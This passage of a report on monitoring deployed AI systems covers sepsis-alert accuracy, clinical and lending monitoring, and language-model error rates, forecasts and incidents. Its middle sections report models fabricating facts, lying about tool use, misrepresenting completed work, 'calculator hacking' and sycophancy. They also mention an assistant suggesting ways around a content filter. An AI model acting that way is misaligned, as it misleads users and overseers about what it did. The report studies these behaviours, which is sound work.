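| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% | 7.3 hours |
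| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% | 4.2 hours |

The old version, run on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. The new version is clearly better, and its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test.

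Most of its alerts are still false. MetroHealth had the lowest false alarm rate but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The thresholds differ so much that a hospital cannot simply copy another's. The 60% detection rate excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour, because the model cannot score them reliably before a blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the detection rate there to 42%.

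### Accuracy as models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied how errors grow with the time since a model's training. The deployments were simulated. The researchers used 32 sets of dated records: flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 shares, delays at four outpatient clinics, and two weather series from Basel. They applied four types of model to each, which gave 128 combinations. For each combination, they ran 20,000 trials in which they trained the model on one year of data and tested it on data from a later date. Their measure was

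relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error at training time

A value of 2 means the squared error has doubled. Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the combinations, but they don't say how much the error had to rise for a model to count as degraded. A model whose error rose by 5% might therefore count the same as one whose error rose tenfold.

The same ratio can reflect different losses of accuracy. The models initially explained 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome. If the squared error doubles and the variation stays the same, a model that explained 90% still explains 80%, while one that explained 70% explains only 40%. With share prices, the ratio can rise even when the model is as good as before, because the squared error quadruples if a share doubles in price and the model's percentage errors stay the same. The 91% is not an estimate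 for deployed models in general, since 26 of the 32 data sets came from US airports or large US companies.

On the same weather records, a neural network began to deteriorate after about a year, while a linear model remained accurate for several years. An alarm based only on the inputs would give the same reading for both models, so it could not show which one had failed. The errors of some flight-delay and waiting-time models also rose and fell over the year, although the original data showed no seasonal pattern. A team that compares each month's error rate with the previous month's could mistake such a cycle for lasting deterioration.

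### Monitoring in live clinical use

Reports from routine monitoring are still rare. One reason may be that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after release, a figure that Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*.

The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, runs 17 of its own radiology algorithms more than 10,000 times a week in total. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how it has monitored them since 2024. Software emails technical staff about failures. Each week, staff check how often each algorithm ran, how often it failed, and whether scanner settings or patient characteristics have changed. They use control charts and several common drift statistics, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. An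 alert also goes off when a new scanner model appears or a measurement falls outside its previous range.

Three of the signals that they describe led to action:

| Signal | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm that maps nerve tracts stopped running | A change in the scan's description stopped the software from forwarding images | Staff ran it on request, then corrected the forwarding rules |
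| An algorithm that outlines the prostate stopped running | A change to the technical systems prevented forwarding | The clinic retired it, as an alternative was already in use |
| Reviews of a body-composition algorithm rose sharply | One new user was reviewing results by mistake | The team explained the correct procedure and revised its training material |

None of these signals measured diagnostic accuracy. Two showed that an algorithm had stopped running, which can harm patients if staff rely on the algorithm. When an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed, for instance, the median time to finish the work rose from 19 minutes to 44. These cases show that simple counts can find faults, but calculating a false alarm rate would also require a record of the alerts for which no fault was found.

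A week with no runs is strong evidence of a fault only for frequently used algorithms. The nerve-tract algorithm normally ran 29 times a week, so a week without a run was almost certainly abnormal. The clinic's least-used algorithm runs about three times a week. If requests arrive independently, about 5% of weeks will have no requests by chance, or two to three weeks a year.

A British monitor has so far been tested only in simulation. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran stored chest X-rays from two hospital trusts through two commercial AI products. At the first trust, the monitor flagged 78 of 898 images as unusual. That count is a poor measure of how common poor images were, because the method sets its threshold near the level that 10% of images exceed. About 90% of the flagged images had a real quality problem,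 such as poor positioning, which is a more informative result. The researchers did not check whether the AI products made more errors on those images.

The monitor also raised four alarms about changes in how often the products reported particular findings. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts, so some of the four may be false. The trial did not include corrective action. For the second trust, the researchers could not analyse images or findings because the system had deleted the raw data after 30 days.

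At that second trust, the staff who reviewed the AI's results agreed with it more often over time, with the fitted trend rising from about 70% to about 83% over ten sessions. They may have learned when to rely on the AI, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. A hospital that used their agreement as a label would record an improvement in either case.

### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

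A sepsis alert is supposed to make staff act. If they prevent the outcome, the records will show a false alarm, so the model looks less accurate the more outcomes staff prevent. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients, and 60 of those flagged would deteriorate without treatment, along with 40 of the other 800. The model's positive predictive value is 30% and its detection rate is 60%. If staff prevent 30 of the 60 flagged patients from deteriorating, the records show only 30 correct alerts out of 200, or 15%, and the detection rate appears to fall to 30 out of 70, or 43%.

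Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, estimated the size of this effect in simulations. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the measured detection rate was about 40% too low in relative terms, and the positive predictive value about 65% too low, even though the model had not changed.

Their correction adds the prevented cases back:

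true predictive value = observed predictive value + (share of all patients whose outcome staff prevented / share of patients flagged)

In the example, staff prevented the outcome in 3% of all patients and the model flagged 20%, so the corrected value is 15% + 3%/20%, or 30%. The hospital cannot observe the 3% directly, so it has to estimate it from how much the treatment reduces risk and how many more patients receive it because of the model. If treatment lowers a patient's risk by 30 percentage points and the share of patients treated rises from 10% to 20%, the result is 3%. This estimate is wrong if treated and untreated patients differ in ways the records don't capture.

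A hospital could monitor the rate of missed cases among unflagged patients, which needs no correction as long as the model affects treatment only through its alerts. Of the 800 patients without an alert, 40 (5%) deteriorated, and that rate would be the same whether or not staff acted on the other 200. The hospital could also withhold alerts for a random group of patients and measure accuracy there, but Ansari and colleagues warn that this raises ethical concerns once the model is part of standard care.

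Sepsis alerts may well have this effect. The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found that introducing them was associated with a 19% lower risk of death across 18 studies. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* therefore raises the possibility that poor results such as those from Michigan partly reflect successful treatment. If staff responded only to alerts, successful treatment can't explain most of the 1,709 missed cases there, because those patients had no alerts. For the true detection rate to have been 60%, staff would have had to prevent about 1,720 more cases among flagged patients, about twice the number that occurred among them.

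The opposite error, in which an accuracy-based indicator misses real harm, is more dangerous. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will die despite treatment, so doctors withhold treatment. The patients die, the prediction appears correct, and the AUC stays high even though the model is causing deaths.

Alerts can also influence the labels used to evaluate them. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if staff had ordered antibiotics and a test for infection, among other criteria, so an alert that prompts those orders makes a case more likely to be counted. They found no significant change in recorded sepsis after the new version was introduced. This is somewhat reassuring, but the old version had already been sending alerts in the same hospitals.

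### When the outcome is never observed

A lender cannot observe whether the applicants it refused would have defaulted. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, refuses 3,000 based on its model's predictions, and sees 280 defaults among the 7,000 loans it makes. It knows that 4% of its borrowers defaulted, but it cannot calculate what share of all would-be defaulters the model identified, because it doesn't know how many were among the 3,000 it refused.

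| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | All potential defaulters | Share the model caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (150) | 430 | 35% |
| 20% (600) | 880 | 68% |

The bank's records are identical in both cases. The default rate is also a poor measure of the model's quality over time, because the bank can lower it by refusing more people. If the model starts rejecting reliable applicants, the bank loses business and those people lose access to credit, but default statistics do not include these losses.

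The most direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse. If 20 of 100 such borrowers default, the bank loses money on those 20 loans but can estimate the default rate for the whole refused group at 20%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

Hospitals face the same problem if they let an AI system report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. If the system misses a cancer, there is no label for it until the patient returns with symptoms. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random sample of these images. This is cheaper than the bank's experiment and adds no risk for patients. By the 3/n rule, though, radiologists would have to read about 3,000 images without finding a missed abnormality to show that the rate of missed abnormalities is below one in 1,000.

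### Which indicators gave warning

Of the four indicators, only drift has a record of early warning in these studies, and the harm was disruption to the service. The alert share rose about two weeks before Michigan paused its sepsis alerts, and run counts at the Mayo Clinic revealed forwarding faults. Neither study linked an alarm to worse patient outcomes. None of these records compares drift alarms with later loan defaults.

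The nearest equivalents to anomalous prompts are the unusual scanner settings that the Mayo Clinic tracks and the unusual X-rays that the British trial flagged. Neither has a measured link to errors. None of the studies tracked the share of low-confidence outputs. Fabrication rates don't apply to a model that produces only a risk score.

Hospitals that use the sepsis model already hold much of the data for a better test. They could calculate each month's drift and average risk score, wait for the outcomes, and count how often a change in either came before a rise in sepsis cases among unflagged patients.

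## Measurements on live language-model traffic

A hospital learns whether a patient developed sepsis, but nobody records whether each answer from a chatbot was true, so a company that wants an error rate for live conversations has to check the answers itself, usually with a judge model. OpenAI has published several sets of these error rates since August 2025, mostly in system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models.

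### The GPT-5 system card

For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI chose prompts to represent real ChatGPT conversations and let the models search the web. A judge model, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from each response and looked for major and minor errors. The results appear in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
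|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 Main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

From these figures, GPT-5 Thinking made about 7.5 claims per response and about one incorrect claim for every three responses, but only one response in 21 had a major error. Most of the incorrect claims must have been minor, or several must have occurred in the same response. The share of responses with a major error therefore depends heavily on where the judge draws the line between major and minor.

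OpenAI also had people assess claims the judge had extracted, and they agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. Staff who inspected the disagreements found that the judge tended to identify more real errors than the people did. This supports the judge somewhat, but the people disagreed with it on a quarter of the claims, far more than the 4.5% it marked as incorrect for GPT-5 Thinking. The check also couldn't reveal claims the judge had failed to extract. OpenAI doesn't report the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so outsiders can't correct the rates for its errors. The nearly threefold difference between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking is probably more reliable than either model's rate, provided the judge makes similar mistakes on both.

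### Later system cards

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 in December, describes almost the same method. It gives the main rates only in charts, and Aigazine, a news site, reports their values. GPT-5 Thinking appears in both cards, with very different results:

| Model and card | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
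| GPT-5 Thinking, December 2025 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, December 2025 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Between the two cards, GPT-5 Thinking's claim rate fell by three quarters and its response rate rose by half. An improvement in the model is unlikely to explain both changes. If responses in the second measurement still contained about 7.5 claims, almost nine in ten incorrect claims would have to be major errors. More likely, the responses were longer or the judge used different standards. Within the December card, GPT-5.2's claim rate is 27% lower than GPT-5's. Comparing GPT-5.2's 0.8% with GPT-5's 4.5% from the earlier card would instead give a fall of 82%.

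Later cards change the prompts as well:

| Card | Conversations used | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | Past conversations with a newly generated final response | Estimated rates of deceptive behaviour |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Conversations that users had flagged for factual errors | Change in errors since GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Fact-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes conversations | Share of claims and of responses with any factual error |

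OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no separate fabrication test among its baseline safety evaluations. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model's individual claims are "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contain an error only 3% less often because it makes more claims. Taken literally, the first figure means at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims in these conversations were correct. OpenAI may instead mean that errors fell by 23%.

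The Verge (2026) reported larger improvements for the next model, GPT-5.5 Instant, which made 52.5% fewer fabricated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer incorrect claims in conversations that users had flagged. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) warns that these tests use deliberately difficult cases and do not measure how common errors are in ChatGPT. Its response-level error rate also counts any factual error, whereas the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 cards counted only major ones.

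A test made from past failures can favour a new model. Suppose two models each get 5% of questions wrong, but different ones. On the questions the old model got wrong, the new one would look almost perfect, even though customers would see just as many errors.

The most recent card is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI later added a caution to the card's alignment section that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The card's summary of safety results again uses challenging requests from live traffic, this time to compare how safely the models respond.

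A falling rate on live traffic can also hide a new weakness. OpenAI ran a monitor that reads the model's reasoning on conversations from a trial before GPT-5.2's release. The monitor classed 1.6% of responses as deceptive, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. The category includes invented facts and citations, false claims about the use of tools, and answers more confident than the reasoning behind them. But in a test that asked about missing images and set strict rules for the answer's format, the share of deceptive responses rose from 34.3% for GPT-5.1 to 88.8% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 prioritised instructions such as "Only output an integer" over admitting that it had no image. An organisation that uses the model to read scanned forms could therefore see more fabrications after an update that reduced deception across ChatGPT.

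### Benchmark rates for the same models

GPT-5 Thinking's fabrication rate ranges from under 1% to 40% across benchmarks. The SimpleQA figures in the table come from OpenAI, and the FActScore and LongFact figures come from Weights & Biases, which makes software for developing AI models.

| Test | Unit | GPT-5 Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, without search | Question | 40% | 46% |
| ChatGPT traffic, with search | Claim | 4.5% | 12.7% |
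| FActScore | Claim | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| LongFact, two sets of questions | Claim | 0.7% and 0.8% | 4.5% and 5.1% |

The choice of prompts explains part of the gap. SimpleQA uses factual questions with short answers, FActScore uses requests for biographies of notable people, and LongFact uses requests for detailed accounts of objects or concepts. ChatGPT users also ask about their own affairs, recent events and subjects with little published information.

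Search also affects the fabrication rate. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), an article on a personal website, cites a report in Mashable that GPT-5.2 Thinking had an average fabrication rate of 10.9%, and a lower one with web browsing. The 10.9% is probably the share of responses with a major error, in which case search reduced it by almost half, to 5.8%. Compared with GPT-5.1, the rate was 14% lower without search and 34% lower with it, so the larger improvement would not apply to a bank that runs the model without search.

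Much of the remaining difference in error rates comes from the unit being scored. A SimpleQA answer normally contains one difficult claim, so an error makes the whole answer wrong. A biography may contain dozens of claims, many of them easy, which lowers the error rate per claim.

Models can also lower their fabrication rate by declining to answer. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 Thinking Mini answered 26% of questions wrongly, against 75% for its predecessor, o4-mini, but its share of right answers also fell slightly, from 24% to 22%. It apparently declined to answer about half the questions. This is safer for users, but it doesn't mean that the model can answer more questions correctly. By contrast, the newsletter writer karozieminski quotes a finding by the testing company Artificial Analysis that GPT-5.5 is more likely to attempt questions it can't answer correctly.

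Measured progress also depends on the test. From o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, the error rate fell by 13% on SimpleQA, 65% on ChatGPT traffic and more than 80% on FActScore and LongFact. The company Vectara tests whether a model keeps to a text it has been given. GPT-5's error rate on that test was only slightly lower than GPT-4o's, at 1.4% against 1.49%, according to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. Of these tests, Vectara's is the closest to the work of the invented bank's assistant, which answers from documents.

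Test results can be similar to results on live traffic when the test prompts resemble that traffic. OpenAI tested GPT-5 Main for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, on conversations chosen to represent normal use. Its score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early trials on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common in conversations with free users and 75% less common in those with paying users. This is only one comparison, and measuring sycophancy doesn't require checking facts.

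The Anthropic results restated in *Honesty & Hallucinations* also come from benchmarks. Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of the questions on the 100Q-Hard test correctly and gave uncertain responses to 12.9%, so the remaining 27% of its answers were presumably wrong. Converting that figure into a rate for ordinary conversations would require knowing how many of them contain questions of similar difficulty.

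### Forecasting errors from past conversations

OpenAI has tried to predict how often a new model will misbehave before releasing it. The method, described by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, works as follows:

1. The team draws a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details, and keeps each conversation up to that message.
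2. The new model writes the next response.
3. One automated check looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, while judge models count the known kinds. These counts are the forecast.
4. After release, the same judges count the same behaviours in real responses.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. They revised the forecasts after the model's release but before anyone on the team had seen the real rates. The table shows five of the behaviours, in cases per 100,000 responses.

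| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Lies about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Misrepresented completion of work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast for its rate was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error of all. The forecast for fabricated facts was less than half the previous model's rate, but the actual rate rose by a fifth. The forecast that the rate of lies about tools would triple was correct.

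Overall, the simulation predicted rates about as well as assuming that each would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. An earlier analysis had given it the better average because the researchers had entered 74 instead of 268 as the previous rate of fabricated facts. The simulation was more accurate than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For disallowed content, such as hate speech, it correctly predicted the direction of changes this large in 12 of 13 cases across three releases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's difficult test prompts.

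To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also regenerated GPT-5.4's responses to its own later conversations. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers say they have since fixed a likely cause, a difference in how the two systems generated responses.

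Tools are harder to simulate, because a model that edits files or searches a database needs realistic results. In a test on OpenAI employees' coding sessions, another model imitated the tools. Without extra information, a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the matching code, past tool results and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

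The measured rate also depends heavily on how fabrication is defined. GPT-5.2 fabricated facts in 0.27% of responses by this count, while its system card apparently reported major factual errors in 5.8%, a rate more than 20 times as high. The forecast counts fabrication as a form of misconduct, and the judge reads the model's reasoning, so honest mistakes probably don't count. Many responses in the sample may also contain no factual claims. A customer who acts on a wrong answer suffers the same loss whether the answer was fabricated or an honest mistake, so the bank would want to count both.

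Like any random sample, the simulation can miss rare failures, such as a fault that occurs once in ten million conversations. In its comparison of the methods, OpenAI therefore recommends traditional tests for severe but rare risks.

The ChatGPT data used for the forecasts exclude companies that connect to a model through their own software, as the bank would. They also exclude business accounts, conversations with attached files and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. So the bank would have to replay its own customers' questions through an updated assistant, using the same documents and tools as the live service.

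Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share their chats. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI cautions that people who volunteer their conversations may leave out sensitive ones, and that AI use has changed since the collection was made.

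### Usage analysis as a baseline

A company needs a description of normal traffic before it can tell whether traffic has changed, preferably one that doesn't require employees to read private conversations. Anthropic introduced a tool called Clio for this purpose in 2024. A language model summarises features of each conversation, such as its topic, and the system turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones. A model then gives each group a title and a description without personal details. The system discards groups with too few users, since a small group could identify someone, and arranges the rest from broad subjects to specific tasks. Anthropic has used the same approach in its Economic Index, a series of reports begun in 2025 on the kinds of work people do with Claude.

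The groups' shares of traffic can serve as a baseline for drift, and staff can see from the groups' titles which topic has grown. But the groups don't include error rates, and the minimum group size that protects privacy could hide ten attackers or a hundred Welsh-speaking customers.

Removing personal details can also distort the measurements. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on past conversations, the estimated rate of fabricated facts rose. OpenAI suspects that some of the rise is false, because removing these details can make a sound response look fabricated. For example, if the software replaces a customer's name in the question but not in the answer, the judge may conclude that the assistant invented the name. OpenAI also suspects that this may have affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently.

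A baseline from a single week may be misleading even if the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more while one model was in service than it changed between models. For the behaviours that varied most, the change between models was larger. OpenAI also altered its instructions to the models during these periods, so not all of the variation came from users. The bank's control limits for its fabrication rate should allow for such variation, and the bank should record every change to the assistant's instructions.

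### Complaints, corrections and other user signals

Users who complain about an answer, correct it or click "thumbs down" provide a free check on live traffic. This feedback is useful only if users notice errors and react to them more often than they do to accurate answers they dislike.

The most relevant evidence comes from *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), a study at OpenAI that used judge models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and then to assess whether the assistant had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

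Most violations can occur outside the flagged group even when the risk inside it is doubled. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 5% of conversations and violations are twice as common in those conversations. They then contain 2 × 5 / (2 × 5 + 95), or about 10%, of all violations, and the other 90% occur in conversations where the user's mood doesn't worsen. These shares are the same whether violations are common or rare, as long as the ratio is two.

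AI judges also identified the violations, and they could see the user's reaction. Seeing an angry reply may make a judge more likely to find fault with the answer before it. Sheahan compared judges with human experts on a separate set of conversations, and the newer models agreed better with the experts about how serious a problem was. A test of user signals would also need reviewers who see only the assistant's answers.

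In some cases, user feedback helped reveal the assistant's mistakes. One user asked for a small program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, and the assistant wrote one that deleted entire rows. Because the request was ambiguous, the mistake became obvious only when the user reported the lost data. Another user felt an earthquake and repeatedly questioned the assistant's claim that there had been no recent one in the area. The user's local knowledge gave the judge a reason to doubt the assistant's outdated sources. In a third case, though, the user was annoyed because the assistant's suggestions for getting around a content filter kept failing. That kind of complaint gives a bank little reason to suspect its own assistant's answers.

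After GPT-5's release, Al-Sibai's *GPT-5 Is Making Huge Factual Errors, Users Say* quoted a user who wondered how often they accepted wrong information without checking it. Such complaints can't confirm the improvement in OpenAI's rates, but they don't contradict it either, because even a low error rate produces many errors in a service as large as ChatGPT.

Thumbs-down clicks can be a weak signal of wrong answers. Suppose the bank's assistant gives 100,000 answers in a week, of which 3,000 are wrong. Customers notice 10% of the wrong answers and click "thumbs down" on a fifth of those, for 60 clicks. They also click it on 1% of the correct answers, perhaps because they dislike the fee, which adds 970. If the number of wrong answers doubles, the total rises from 1,030 to 1,060. That increase of 30 is smaller than the usual random variation of about 32. The bank would do better to read the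 comments, since two customers who mention the same wrong fee may lead staff to a faulty document.

Experts who correct or override a system know more than most customers, but they can become less attentive. This is one possible reason why staff at the British hospital trust increasingly agreed with the AI. The bank could test its employees by occasionally inserting known errors into draft answers, before any customer sees them, and recording how many the employees correct.

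### No public record of harm

None of these publications reports what happened after an error. A judge can find a wrong dose or legal deadline in a response, but the company doesn't know whether the user acted on it. The published rates therefore cannot show whether a rise in fabrications comes before a rise in injuries or financial losses.

The available series are also too short and irregular for such a test. OpenAI usually reports one rate per model, at release, and the prompts or the judging have changed repeatedly. A useful public series would use a constant method to report a rate every week or month, along with the judge's measured error rates and the dates of confirmed cases of harm from the same service.

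A single organisation can collect data on losses more easily than a chatbot company, because it knows its customers and often learns what happened to them. A bank, for example, could link each confirmed loss to the answer that caused it and check whether the weekly fabrication rate had risen beforehand. With only a few losses a year, it would need several years of records or records pooled with other banks that use the same definitions.

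## What incident reports show about early warning

Incident reports work backwards from a known failure, so they can show which signals were available before anyone recognised the problem. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough public detail to date the main events.

| Case | First fault | First signal | Recognition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering ChatGPT update, 2025 | 24 April | Testers' doubts before release | 27 April | Return to the old version from 28 April |
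| Three infrastructure faults at Anthropic, 2025 | 5 August | User complaints in early August | Investigation from late August | Fixes between 2 and 18 September |
| Three changes to Claude Code, 2026 | 4 March | User complaints in early March | In stages, up to 20 April | Reversals and fixes on 7, 10 and 20 April |
| Deloitte's report for the Australian government, 2025 | Publication in July | An academic's objections in August | By early October | Corrected report and partial refund in October |
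| OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal, 2026 | 19 June | Failed attempts at another agency beforehand | By 12 August | Notice to Australia on 10 September, then tighter controls |

### When user ratings favour the fault

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and supported delusions. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

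OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before release, the update did well on standard test sets and in a small user trial that measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. None of its release tests measured sycophancy.

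The user ratings were not an independent check, because OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks both to train the update and to help judge it. Goodhart's law also applies here, since a model trained to win approval is likely to get good ratings whether or not its answers are good for users. OpenAI believes that adding the clicks to the training signals, combined with the update's other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy under control.

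None of the four indicators would have given a clear warning. Praise for a bad business plan is mostly opinion, so it may contain no fabricated claims. The prompts were ordinary, and confidence scores do not measure flattery. Output drift would probably have triggered an alarm, but so would most updates, so the alarm would not have shown that this one was unusual. A narrower test would have been more useful, for example measuring how often the model agreed with users who were wrong, using the same prompts before and after the update. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and it reported results from one when it released GPT-5 that August.

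### Faults that affect only some requests

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three technical faults that made its Claude models' answers worse:

- **Routing error.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic on 29 August made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
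- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a configuration mistake occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that didn't belong in the answer. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the reply.
- **Compiler bug.** A software change in the same week exposed a hidden bug in the program that translates Anthropic's code for its chips. It sometimes removed the most probable token from the model's choices.

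Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, as complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. Its public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), did not link one of the other faults to Opus 3 until 12 September.

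An overall error rate would have been a poor way to find the routing error. Suppose 3% of normal answers are wrong and misrouting doubles the rate to 6%. The table gives how many answers reviewers would have to check in each group to detect the difference with 80% power.

| Comparison | Error rates | Answers to check in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic before and after 5 August | 3.00% and 3.02% | about 8 million |
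| All traffic before 5 August and in the worst hour | 3.00% and 3.48% | about 21,000 |
| Correctly routed and misrouted requests | 3.00% and 6.00% | about 750 |

Separating traffic by server makes the fault much easier to detect, but counting misrouted requests is simpler and requires no labels. If short requests should never reach the servers for long inputs, the company can count how many do. That count would have risen on the first day, provided the logs recorded each request's length and the server that handled it. The Mayo Clinic used similarly simple run counts to find failures in its radiology systems.

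The apparent size of the problem also depended on whether users or requests were counted. Requests from the same user tended to return to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the period had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

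Tracking how many English answers contained other scripts could have revealed the stray characters as output drift. Anthropic has since added a test for such characters. The low-confidence indicator might have missed them, because the fault gave the wrong tokens high probabilities. The compiler bug, by contrast, removed the most probable token and left the model with less probable ones, so average confidence should have fallen if the system recorded its scores before the faulty step. Anthropic published no confidence measurements to check either prediction against.

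Users were again the first to notice a problem in 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) summarises how three separate changes to the product affected different users at different times. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the details:

| Change | Effect | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays | Users found the agent less capable | 4 March to 7 April |
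| A bug kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | The agent became forgetful and repetitive | 26 March to 10 April |
| A new instruction limited the length of the agent's messages | Programming quality fell | 16 to 20 April |

At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' own use of the product reproduced the problems. Two unrelated changes, one of them an internal experiment, made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce. The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing before release, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, it found a 3% drop on one of them.

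For the reasoning bug, the rate of failed cache lookups in resumed sessions would probably have risen before anyone understood the complaints. After each deletion, the system could no longer reuse text it had already processed and cached. Anthropic believes this is why users also complained that their usage allowances ran out unusually fast. The rate should therefore have jumped on 26 March, 15 days before the fix.

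Anthropic's tests had already shown that reducing reasoning made results slightly worse. The company considered this acceptable in return for faster answers, but its customers disagreed. An indicator could only have confirmed the decline that the company already knew about. The length limit would have shortened the average answer, as Anthropic intended, so measuring answer length could not have shown that the code was getting worse.

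After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous quality checks on live systems. Six months later, users were still the first to notice problems. The 2026 faults were in the products built around the model and did not affect programmers who connected to the model directly, so the fact that users noticed them first does not show that the new checks failed at their original purpose.

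### Fabricated references in a delivered report

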